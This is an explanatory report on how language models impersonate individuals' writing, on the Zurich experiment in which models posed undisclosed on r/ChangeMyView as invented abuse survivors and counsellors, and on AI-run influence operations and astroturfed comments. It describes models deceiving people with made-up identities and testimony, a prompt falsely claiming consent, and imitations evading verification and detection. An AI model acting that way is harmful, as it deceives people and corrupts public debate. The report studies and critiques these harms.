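| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.4661 | 0.4505 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.4874 | 0.4797 | 0% |

DeepSeek, Grok and both GPT models were further in style from the reviewers they imitated than two unrelated reviewers are from each other. This can happen because the models have recognisable styles of their own. A classifier that used only word frequencies could tell which of the six models wrote a review, or whether a human did, about 87% of the time.

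Gemini 3 Pro did best largely by copying. To measure this, the researchers compared sentences by their overlapping runs of three words, using the Jaccard score:

J = runs that both sentences contain / distinct runs in the two sentences combined.

One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini wrote the same sentence with "the developers" in place of "fitbit". The original has seven three-word runs and Gemini's version has eight, with five in common, so their Jaccard similarity is 5 / (7 + 8 − 5) = 0.5. Gemini's highest scores averaged above 0.9 under both the simple prompt and the prompt that forbade copying, whereas two sets of reviews by the same human averaged 0.33. Gemini produced 743 sentences that exactly matched a sample under the simple prompt and 690 under the prompt that forbade copying, compared with 58 in the human comparison.

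Copied sentences can still mislead someone who has never read the originals. But an investigator with the person's old reviews could find the copying with an ordinary text search, without any test of style.

Most of the other models had the opposite problem and repeated the reviewers' phrases less than the reviewers did. Stock phrases are part of how people write, so an instruction to avoid copying may also remove some of the style. Grok's results fit this explanation, since its exact matches fell from 38 to 2 under the detailed prompt while its distance from the target rose. That prompt differed in other ways too, so the ban on copying may not be the cause.

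The choice of reviewers probably made the task easier than usual. Gupta and Ishihara selected the 100 people with the most consistent styles, and even within this group, five of the six models did better with the more consistent writers. An unusual style made no reliable difference. Each person's own reviews were only 0.1313 apart on average, so a model's review could be about twice that distance away and still fall within the threshold of 0.2648. However, the models wrote the reviews around the turn of 2026, and newer models may do better.

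### Emails, text messages and blogs

A forger would more often want to fake a private message than a product review. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) tested GPT-4o on emails, text messages and tweets. The model received samples of one person's writing and rewrote somebody else's text to match them. The four prompting methods ranged from a one-sentence instruction to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and versions and voted on the best.

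Six verification methods then compared each imitation with the target's genuine texts. The researchers converted the scores into log-likelihood ratios, a way of expressing the strength of forensic evidence:

LLR = log [ P(score | same author) / P(score | different authors) ].

A positive value favours the same author, a negative value favours different authors, and a value near zero is inconclusive. The great majority of values were negative for all three kinds of text. One method, AdHominem, often gave values near zero, so its results were more often inconclusive than wrong. No prompting method had a consistent advantage, and the elaborate prompts did no better overall than the single-sentence prompt.

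Some of the methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. With emails, one of these methods, LUAR, had a correct-rejection rate 69% higher than usual. This is probably because GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary and repeated itself less than the people it imitated. Zeng and Nini suggest that some methods may partly be detecting machine writing. If so, part of their success depends on a trait that later models may not share.

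Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, seem at first to have found the opposite for emails. They tested how well six models could imitate 400 journalists, office workers, bloggers and Reddit users. Each model was given five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and wrote its own version of that text. A verification program then compared the two texts. With GPT-4o, 95% of the news articles and 96% of the emails passed as the same author's work, but only 64% of the Reddit posts and 19% of the blog posts did.

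The high pass rates are weak evidence of imitation, because GPT-4o passed nearly as often when given no samples. With only the summary, it passed for 93% of news articles, 85% of emails, 57% of Reddit posts and 8% of blog posts. The samples added only 2 percentage points for news and about 11 for emails. Shared subject matter probably accounts for much of the remaining pass rate, since the program compared two versions of the same content.

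This may also explain why the two studies disagree about emails, although both used GPT-4o and messages by employees of the energy company Enron. Zeng and Nini took the content from a different author, and for three of their six methods they also replaced most content words with grammatical labels before the comparison. This left less shared content to compare, so the results depended more on style. Zeng and Nini's result is therefore better evidence of whether GPT-4o can reproduce a person's style from samples.

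These tests all used fairly simple prompting. In earlier work that Gupta and Ishihara review, more strategic attacks on verification systems did considerably better.

### What readers notice

Human impersonators have also fooled readers but not experts. Zeng and Nini recount the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie during a round-the-world cruise and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists later showed that he used them for a different grammatical function than she did.

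Readers can miss much larger differences between a model's imitation and the person's own words. Herbold and colleagues took 520 answers given by 112 politicians, journalists and other public figures on the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. They had GPT-4 Turbo imitate each speaker answering the same questions, using only a short Wikipedia biography of that speaker. A representative sample of 948 British adults then rated how authentic, coherent and relevant the answers were, without knowing that a model had written some of them.

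On average, participants rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers. The effect size, which runs from 0 (no overall difference) to 1 (every difference favours the same side), was 0.55 when participants saw one answer at a time and 0.28 when they saw the real and imitated answers side by side. But when the researchers attributed a real answer to a randomly chosen public figure, participants found it clearly less authentic. They seem to have judged whether the person would plausibly say this sort of thing, and GPT-4 Turbo could usually meet that standard.

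The real and model-written answers differed noticeably in style. The real speakers often used phrases such as "I think", which the model rarely used, and the model reused far more of the words in the question. A classifier could separate the two kinds of answer with 89% accuracy, but the differences did not lower participants' authenticity ratings. The comparison also favoured the model because the real answers were transcripts of people speaking live on television, while the model produced tidy prose of about 200 words.

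An answer can sound authentic and still misrepresent the speaker. Participants judged about half of the imitations to differ in content from the real answers. The researchers examined 50 of these imitations and found that in 13 the model had taken a different position from the speaker. If the same share holds for the rest of the imitations judged to differ, roughly 13% of all the imitations gave a public figure a position different from the one they had expressed.

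Trained readers are harder to satisfy, at least when the model only has a prompt. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked graduates of leading American creative writing programmes and several models to write short passages in the style of 50 celebrated authors. The graduates also judged the passages in pairs, one by a human and one by a model, without knowing which was which and never judging their own. For faithfulness to the author's style, the odds ratio was 0.16 when the models worked from prompts, and 8.16 after the researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o on an author's complete works. The study divides the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the human's, so if p is the share of comparisons that the model wins,

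OR = (p / (1 − p))².

The model won about 29% of comparisons before fine-tuning and 74% after it. General readers with a college education had no clear preference about style before fine-tuning, but afterwards they favoured the model even more strongly than the experts did. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers.

Fine-tuning also removed most of the signs of machine writing. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Pangram looks for those signs, while authorship verification looks for one person's habits, so passages that evade Pangram might still not pass as the author's own. The readers also compared a model's imitation with a human's, and never had to tell either from a genuine passage by the author.

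People who know someone are best placed to spot an imitation of them. Shi and colleagues had 114 participants hold three-minute text chats, each with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. The participants knew they might be talking to a model, and after each chat they guessed whether they had talked to the person or the model.

| Who was replying | Taken for the real person |
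|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with a sample chat and memory | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a sample chat and memory | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on all available messages, with memory | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

As the last row shows, participants mistook the real person for a machine in almost three chats out of ten, so even a perfect imitation would probably have scored around 71%. The fully fine-tuned model is small and cost less than $5 to train. Its memory helped it answer questions about the person's life, but it still passed 42% of the time without the memory, and the difference in pass rates was well within the margin of error.

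Close friends and siblings were not reliably better at spotting the model unless they often exchanged messages with the person it imitated. Participants did well when they asked about current events or where the person was at that moment, which the models had no information about. Asking outright whether the other side was an AI did not work. Most participants were computer science students in their early twenties with some experience of AI, so other groups might be easier to fool.

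### Predicting a real user's next reply

Social scientists have a legitimate reason to imitate individuals, which is to simulate how people behave online. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can do this with a task called Conditioned Comment Prediction. The researchers give a model a post and some information about a user, have it write that user's likely reply, and compare the result with the real one.

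The English data were replies on X, formerly Twitter. The researchers fine-tuned small models on 3,800 users and tested them on 650 others, so the models learned about users in general and not about the people in the test. The information about each test user came in two forms: a history of up to 29 earlier posts with the user's replies, and a biography that a larger model had inferred from those replies, covering the user's background, language, beliefs and behaviour.

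These are the average embedding distances between predicted and real replies for Llama-3.1-8B in English:

| Information about the user | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| Past replies | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 0.420 | 0.397 |

Some of the drop from 0.615 to 0.428 in the first column must come from the base model learning the format of replies on X, so the drop overstates how much past replies reveal about a person. With no information about the user, this model, which had no extra fine-tuning, wrote replies more than four times as long as the real ones. With past replies to follow, it got the length nearly right, but almost any user's replies could have taught it the format. The most direct check would be to give the model a different user's history, which the study did not do.

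The biography, by contrast, reduced the distance to 0.513 even though the replies became slightly longer, so it probably helped the model predict what the user would say.

The second column shows how much the model can achieve without knowing anything about the user. Fine-tuning alone brought the distance down to 0.418, which is slightly better than the base model managed with the user's own history. Adding the history to the fine-tuned model reduced it only to 0.399. The share of the total improvement that needed no information about the person is

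(0.615 − 0.418) / (0.615 − 0.399) = 0.197 / 0.216 ≈ 91%.

The remaining 0.019 is a real but small gain.

These distances measure similarity of meaning and can't be compared with the 0.2648 threshold for product reviews. There is also no human baseline showing how similar a user's own replies would be if they answered the same post twice, so it is hard to say how far 0.399 is from the best possible result.

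A low distance can also have nothing to do with imitation. When one user posted that their father had died, the real reply offered condolences. The fine-tuned model's reply, "So sorry for your loss", had a distance of only 0.16, but almost anyone might have written it. In another case, someone complained about a meeting that could have been an email. The real user sympathised, but the fine-tuned model replied "You should be grateful you have a job", at a distance of 0.58.

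### Whether five to ten posts are enough

Schwager and colleagues warn in their ethics discussion that an attacker could convincingly impersonate someone using a few public posts, because fine-tuned models perform well with only 5 to 10 examples of a user's writing. They share their own fine-tuned models only on request. Their experiment doesn't establish that 5 to 10 examples are enough, though the danger may be real.

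The base model needed about five examples before the length and format of its replies became stable. The fine-tuned model's replies were already stable with no examples, and their overlap with the wording of the real replies kept improving up to the limit of 29 examples, with no clear levelling off. These results don't show that an imitation becomes convincing at 5 to 10 posts.

Other studies suggest that so few samples capture only part of a person's style. Wang and colleagues varied the number of samples from 2 to 10 and found little change in how often the texts passed verification. In the chats with acquaintances, the sample conversations contained 15 to 38 messages, and the best prompted model still passed only a quarter of the time. A fine-tuned model needed 500 examples of the person's own messages to match that rate.

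Schwager and colleagues used only automatic measures and didn't ask readers whether a reply seemed to come from the user, so their results don't show whether readers would see through the replies. Most people who see a reply on X have never studied its author's habits, and a plausible reply under the right name and photograph may be enough to deceive them. The *Question Time* participants accepted answers that a model had written without any samples of the speaker's words. Gupta and Ishihara point out that deceiving a person may be much easier than getting past a verification system.

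The gain from a user's history is small when averaged over 650 people, but it may also vary widely between users. Someone with a catchphrase or a single political obsession could be much easier to predict from ten posts than someone who mostly writes "LOL".

The warning has even less support in other languages. In German, fine-tuning made the length and wording of replies more realistic but hardly changed their distance in meaning from the real ones. In Luxembourgish, that distance grew from 0.579 to 0.605 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the model learned how long a comment should be but got worse at predicting what the person would say. The researchers tested only small models in these languages, and a larger one might do better.

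## Invented identities in a live debate forum

A model can invent a stranger from a prompt alone, whereas it usually needs some of a private individual's writing to imitate that person. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used models to argue with people on Reddit under the guise of ordinary members. The invented identities included abuse survivors, trauma counsellors and members of an ethnic minority. The people on the other side of these arguments had not agreed to take part in a study and did not know that a model was writing.

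### The forum and the aim of the study

The experiment took place in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million users. A member posts an opinion, for instance that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more, and invites others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the post. The poster publicly awards a delta (∆) to any comment that leads them to reconsider. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI-generated comments.

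The researchers have never made their names public. In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a summary of their preliminary results, they argued that earlier persuasion experiments took place in artificial settings, often with paid participants who knew they were being observed, so it was unclear whether the results carried over to ordinary life. ChangeMyView offered real arguments between strangers and a visible sign when someone changed their mind.

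The study began as one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. The university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received the project for ethics review in April 2024. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the ethics committee called the forum study "exceptionally challenging" and asked for a better justification. It also advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling the forum's users or moderators.

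### From a post to a reply

A model first screened out posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023, because the training data of at least one of the models ended then. The system then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, keeping the mix of topics and reading difficulty similar across them.

In the generic condition, the models received only the title and text of the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. Someone who had asked about maternity leave in one forum and complained about Ohio property taxes in another would have revealed several of these details. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on older comments that had earned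 deltas, to match the forum's style and unwritten norms. The other two conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

For each post, the system drafted 16 candidate replies. Another model compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament. A researcher read the winning reply, and a semi-automated account posted it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the prompt given to the models included the false statement that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, so there was no need to worry about ethics or privacy.

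The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished collecting data. The moderators told the forum on 26 April.

### The results, and three sets of counts

The researchers reported how often a reply earned a delta in each condition, next to a baseline of direct replies by human users:

| Who replied | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
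| Models, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Model, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

These percentages are based on 478 posts. The models had commented on 1,061, but the researchers discarded the 583 that had been deleted by the end. If the three conditions were about equal in size, roughly 70 replies earned a delta. The rate across all 1,061 posts would be 6.6%, assuming no reply to a deleted post had earned one.

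The first press reports gave larger totals than the public archive, at 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the archive and counted 1,532 comments from 33 accounts in 1,515 threads. The press figure is the number of comments the accounts had reportedly posted, while the archive contains what remained when Reddit authorised the moderators to release it. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* noted deletions as early as April 2025, and Reddit later removed the rest of the accounts' content. Deletion is therefore the most likely reason for the 251 missing comments, though Jaidka and Ahmed do not discuss the gap.

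They also don't explain why the archive covers 1,515 threads when the researchers reported 1,061 posts. The researchers wrote their summary while the experiment was still running, so later comments may account for part of the difference. A few archived comments also come from other Reddit communities.

The reported number of accounts also varies. Heise's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* put it at 13. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, so the 13 may be the ones it had missed. The deltas fit this reading. Published totals ranged from 6 to 12 per account, so 13 accounts would have earned between 78 and 156 deltas, and 33 accounts at least 198. The 137 deltas therefore probably belong to the smaller group.

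The researchers reported that users never raised any suspicion that a model had written the comments, and took this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. Reddit's detection also qualifies this conclusion, since the platform apparently noticed something even though users may well not have.

### Why the human baseline does not give a causal effect

The models had a delta rate of 18%, against 2.7% for human users, but the experiment can't establish that they were more than six times as persuasive, because the researchers randomized only which kind of model reply a post received. Human users chose their own threads and when to write. The models answered only posts that had passed the screening, and the researchers describe no such screening for the human baseline. The models' advantage remained when the researchers checked whether it came from replying quickly.

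The two rates are also different kinds of average. The human baseline pools all direct replies, so a crowded thread counts many times over, whereas the models left about one reply per post. Suppose one thread has 4 replies and another has 46, and each poster awards a single delta. The pooled rate is 2/50, or 4%. Yet a perfectly average user who wrote one reply in each thread would expect a rate of

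½ × (1/4 + 1/46) ≈ 13.6%,

more than three times as high, without being any more persuasive than the others. The researchers' summary gives no thread sizes, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap arose this way. They also compared the models with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and placed the personalised replies in the 99th percentile. But these users, too, had chosen which threads to enter.

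A delta is also weaker evidence than a measured change in opinion. Nobody asked the posters how strongly they held their view before and after, or whether the change lasted. Some would have changed their minds anyway, perhaps after a human made the same point. To estimate the causal effect, the researchers would have had to leave a random share of eligible posts alone and compare how often posters in the two groups changed their minds.

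The comparison between the model conditions is more reliable because it was randomised, although the deletions could have unbalanced the groups. Personalised replies earned deltas 1.2 percentage points more often than generic ones. With about 159 posts in each condition, the 95% interval for that difference is roughly −7 to +10 points, so the result is compatible with the small effects of personalisation found in much larger experiments. The community-aligned model earned deltas about half as often as the generic mixture. Imitating earlier winners evidently did not help, but that condition also lacked the two other models, which may have written better replies.

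### The defence and the objections

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes the note in which the researchers defended the study to the moderators. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject's importance to society justified this, and that announcing the models would have made the study unfeasible. They called the setting ethical because people on ChangeMyView ask for arguments against their own views, and said they had checked every comment by hand to make sure it was not harmful.

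The last point is the weakest, because if a researcher read every comment, a researcher also approved the model-generated ones written in the voice of a rape victim. The reviewers therefore did not count lying about who was speaking as harmful. The Decoder found that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities and supported the death penalty for drunk drivers who cause fatal accidents. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, also doubted the value of the review, citing a comment with an invented personal background.

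The argument from missing evidence is more serious. The moderators replied that safer methods existed, and pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models on a downloaded copy of ChangeMyView data without posting to the forum. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that OpenAI used recruited testers. But recruited testers know they are in a study, which is the limitation the Zurich researchers wanted to avoid. A later eight-week chatbot experiment by Kalla and two colleagues partly addresses this problem by showing that researchers can test hidden persuasion without entering someone else's community. However, a private chatbot is a different setting from a public debate, and ChangeMyView participants are unusually willing to reconsider their views.

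In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst accepts that researchers may sometimes go without prior consent, if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. They must tell people afterwards and let them withdraw their data. In her view, the researchers also needed the moderators' permission, just as they would need a school's permission to run a study there. The study would probably not have counted as low-risk, because it included an invented trauma counsellor and people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. But Hurst admits that, as a committee member, she might not have foreseen that a model would pose as a trauma counsellor.

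The moderators objected to the false identities and also to the personalisation, which they called invasive and said the researchers had added without going back to the ethics committee. The researchers answered that they had used only broad traits and a two-step process that protected privacy. The Decoder found this hard to reconcile with the study's preregistration, which included instructions for the model to use personal information to make its arguments more persuasive. The moderators said they were not hostile to research, and listed earlier studies that the forum had helped with.

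Other critics were more concerned about the forum than about its individual members. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen and said it had caused harm. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were arguing with humans, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Reviewing comments one at a time could not have prevented this harm, because it does not depend on whether any particular comment upset anyone. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, Dominique Sprumont, president of the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, criticised the researchers for deliberately breaking the rules that members' trust was based on. He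 also thought the science was dubious, which he saw as an ethical failing in itself.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers.

### What the university did

The university's position shifted within days. In its first reply to the moderators' complaint, it said it had investigated and formally warned the principal investigator. It declined to block publication, which it said was outside its remit, and judged that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk. After the story spread, a spokesperson said the university would investigate, and that the faculty's ethics committee intended to adopt a stricter review process and to coordinate with online communities before such experiments.

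The university also disclaimed responsibility. It told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the study, and that no Zurich researchers or students were working on it while it ran. However, the researchers' summary cited the approval of the university's ethics committee. The disclaimer is also hard to reconcile with a formal warning to the principal investigator, unless that person was not the departed lead researcher. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the apparent profiling of Reddit users but did not yet know whether to look into the university or individuals, and had not opened a formal investigation.

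The researchers eventually offered the community a full apology, decided not to publish, and said that they had permanently stopped using the data. They also withdrew public access to their summary, though Retraction Watch kept a copy. Reddit banned the accounts and improved its automated detection. By late May 2025, Reddit was also increasing its efforts to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed's account of the consequences, written a year later, mentions the bans, the withdrawn summary and the formal warning, but no lawsuit.

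### How often the models claimed an identity

Others can still study what the models wrote by using the released comments, even though the original team has given up its data. Jaidka and Ahmed coded all 1,532 comments for two uses of identity. "Identity targeting" means referring to the other person's demographic, political or personal characteristics, such as religion, age or a history of trauma. "Identity adoption" means claiming an identity in the first person, such as being an immigrant, a veteran or a lawyer.

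They found targeting in 707 comments (46.1%) and adoption in 657 (42.9%). At least one of the two appeared in 1,030 comments (67.2%), so 334 contained both.

Llama-3.3-70B coded each comment separately, using written definitions, and extracted the exact words that justified each label. For the identity labels, Jaidka and Ahmed checked 50 positive and 50 negative cases and found no systematic errors. Even if all 50 positive cases had been right, as many as 6% of all positive labels could still be wrong.

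The published examples suggest a bigger problem with the 67.2% targeting figure, which is that it defines targeting too loosely. One comment counts because it mentions "teenagers", and another because it mentions "Eastern religions" and "Abrahamic faiths", though none of these phrases describes the person who wrote the post. Almost any comment on a social question could qualify by that standard. The 42.9% is a better guide to how often the models made up a person, though it covers small claims, such as having a job in tech, as well as grave ones.

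A separate set of labels recorded what each comment relied on for authority. Of the comments, 74.8% cited outside sources such as laws or research, 64.7% appealed to direct personal experience, and only 3.9% claimed formal credentials. A model has no personal experience of school detention or army life, so if the 64.7% figure is correct, most of the comments contained something made up about the writer. Jaidka and Ahmed did not validate these labels on this set of comments, but relied on an earlier check of the same scheme in the same field.

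Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the models argued very differently from people. In earlier studies of ChangeMyView, most human comments made no claim to authority, and those that did appealed more often to experience than to outside sources. But those human comments came from other threads and other projects. The models' comments had a median length of 226 words, long enough to include both a statistic and an anecdote, so a fair comparison would need human comments of similar length. The forum also requires every direct reply to challenge the post, which makes the finding that 93.3% of the models' comments expressed disagreement less informative than it seems. Jaidka and Ahmed name a comparison within the same threads as a priority for later work.

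The release does not identify which model wrote each archived comment or which experimental condition the comment belonged to. Three models drafted the generic and personalised replies, and the tournament could pick a draft by any of them. The Decoder suggested that the invented identities were part of the personalised condition. This is plausible, since a model told that it is addressing a young woman might reply as an invented young woman, but the archive can't confirm it. The archive contains only the winning drafts, so if the judging model favoured personal stories, they would be more common among the posted comments than among all the drafts.

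### What an invented life story adds to an argument

Some comments lose little of their value if a model wrote them. One in the archive defends Costco's roast chicken by saying that the company sells about 100 million a year and that the seasoning is perfect. Readers can look up the sales figure and judge the seasoning for themselves.

Readers have only the writer's word for a life story. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces a comment arguing that a "men vs women" narrative hurts the most vulnerable. The writer claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen this first-hand. That claim makes an opinion look like a witness report, which a sensible reader would give some weight. The deception therefore involves false evidence as well as a false name.

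Group membership can also make a speaker seem more credible. Another account wrote "as a Black man" and criticised the Black Lives Matter movement. Readers might attribute such criticism to prejudice if it came from an outsider, but it seems more sincere from a member of the group because it appears to go against the speaker's own side. The invented identity also misleads readers about what Black people think by adding a dissenter who doesn't exist. The blog post *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments* quotes a statement by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research that counts the misrepresented groups among those the study wronged.

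One account described abuse at age 15 by a 22-year-old woman. Few people would ask for proof of such a painful story, and the forum's civility norms further discourage asking.

In the comments on Retraction Watch's report, one reader argued that a text has its effect through its words, whoever wrote them, and that everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym anyway. That is about right for the roast chicken, but not for testimony, which has value only if the witness exists. A pseudonym hides a name but does not normally imply that the writer's experiences are invented. People do lie about their lives online, but a model can produce a suitable past for every thread. Another reader wondered whether a model's "single Black parent" would reflect actual parents or a remix of stereotypes.

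The released data cannot settle whether these stories persuaded anyone. The 137 deltas are reasonable evidence that some posters reconsidered after reading the models' comments, although some forum members asked how the researchers could know that the posters were human. But the deltas don't show which part of a comment persuaded them. The researchers never randomly varied whether a reply contained a life story, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed only the text of the comments, without linking it to deltas. Even with that link, the result would be hard to interpret, because stories of abuse presumably cluster in threads about abuse, where posters may be easier or harder to persuade than in other threads.

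A cleaner test would randomly show consenting participants one of two versions of the same reply that differ only in the sentences about the writer's life. Those sentences could have only a small effect. In laboratory conversations, models have persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and three-quarters of the Reddit comments also cited outside sources.

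## Groups of false accounts and the online text that researchers collect

The Zurich accounts mostly worked alone, so people argued with one false account at a time. An operator with many accounts can also have them agree with one another in front of the same audience. This misleads both readers and researchers who later collect the discussion as a sample of public opinion about how many people hold a view.

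### How false agreement works

Suppose the residents of a town are arguing online about a new bus lane, and one operator runs 30 fake accounts in favour of it. The invented people behind them include a shopkeeper who expects more customers, a nurse who wants to reach her shifts on time, and a driver who admits to having changed their mind. An undecided resident sees 30 people who seem to have reached the same conclusion for different reasons, which would be fairly good evidence for the bus lane if those people were real.

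Agreement is most informative when people judge independently. Suppose each of n people makes an estimate whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The error in their average then has variance

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Averaging cuts the variance to σ²/30 if the 30 people judge independently (ρ = 0). If one operator decides what all of them say (ρ = 1), the variance stays at σ², the same as for one person.

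In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) call such false agreement "synthetic consensus". They argue that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, and may then spread the apparent consensus themselves. Automated accounts could repeat a message thousands of times long before language models existed, but their similar wording and timing made them easier to catch than accounts run by a model, which can write every comment differently.

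Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of model-run accounts with five properties. The accounts keep lasting identities and memories, and they pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content. They adapt in real time to how people and platforms react, need little human oversight, and can operate across several platforms.

### What has happened and what is projected

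According to the article, deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has also copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers' web crawlers will collect them as training text.

Much of the rest is projection. One operator might run thousands of personas, test millions of small variations in wording, and slowly change what a community considers normal. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms conditional because they depend on platforms that reward coordinated messages, and because people may respond by moving to smaller groups or relying more on verified news outlets. They also propose an AI Influence Observatory to pool evidence about such campaigns.

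In the best-studied earlier campaign, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human operators to run false accounts on Twitter in 2016. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eady and colleagues, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues don't conclude that the campaign failed, because it may also have aimed to spread distrust. They expect AI to remove the limits on cost and speed that human operators face.

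That expectation may be right, but the 2016 figures suggest that the problem was too few readers. Cheaper writing would solve this only if more or better posts reached more people.

### Operations disclosed in 2026

Much of the public evidence about recent operations comes from the companies whose models the operators used. These companies can read prompts and drafts that outside researchers never see. But each company sees only what its own model contributed and has a commercial interest in how dangerous that contribution looks.

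OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had the model edit status reports on "cyber special operations", which involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of false accounts on scores of platforms. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without its help. These details come from the operators, who had reason to exaggerate in their status reports, but OpenAI did find online activity consistent with some of the tactics.

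Another group in the same report, linked to the Russian network Rybar, had ChatGPT write batches of short comments. Accounts that appeared to be in different parts of the world then posted them on X and Telegram. Across the report's cases, some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concludes that the popularity of the posting account mattered more than the use of AI. Comparing posts within a batch keeps the operator and the model the same, but the posts still differed in content and were not assigned to accounts at random.

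OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more Chinese groups, most of whose posts had little or no visible engagement. One group posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills, often next to links to genuine news stories. The other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest category on the Breakout Scale, which grades influence operations by how far they spread. OpenAI has an interest in the subject, because it needs data centres and because related accounts spread false claims about ChatGPT. Many Americans sincerely worry about electricity bills, so a researcher collecting posts on the subject could not identify the false accounts' posts by their opinions.

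A Russian operation in Latin America spread much further and relied less on AI-written posts. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was the employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that OpenAI rated this operation Category 5, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, and that the operators mainly used the models to write internal reports.

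An Iranian group disclosed at the same time did better by placing articles in outlets with existing audiences than by posting batches of social media comments to simulate widespread opinion. The comments got few likes, views or replies. But about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 articles under the names of seven journalists the group had invented, and one of those outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

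In the closest match to a swarm, Anthropic banned a customer who used Claude to help coordinate more than a hundred social media accounts for paying political clients. The other operations had lasting identities, varied wording and a presence on several platforms, but people still did much of the work. In October 2026, OpenAI judged that the Russian and Iranian campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". None of these cases shows how many people changed their minds, because views, followers and official denials measure only attention.

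### Public comments under real people's names

False agreement can also reach governments directly. American agencies invite public comments on proposed rules, and officials and researchers read them as signs of what people want. Campaigners sometimes use these comments to fake grassroots support, a practice known as astroturfing.

In June 2025 the air pollution authority for much of Southern California voted on whether to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times investigation, found that more than 20,000 comments opposing the fees had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. The authority normally receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item. Its cybersecurity team contacted a small number of the supposed senders. Of the five who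 replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them.

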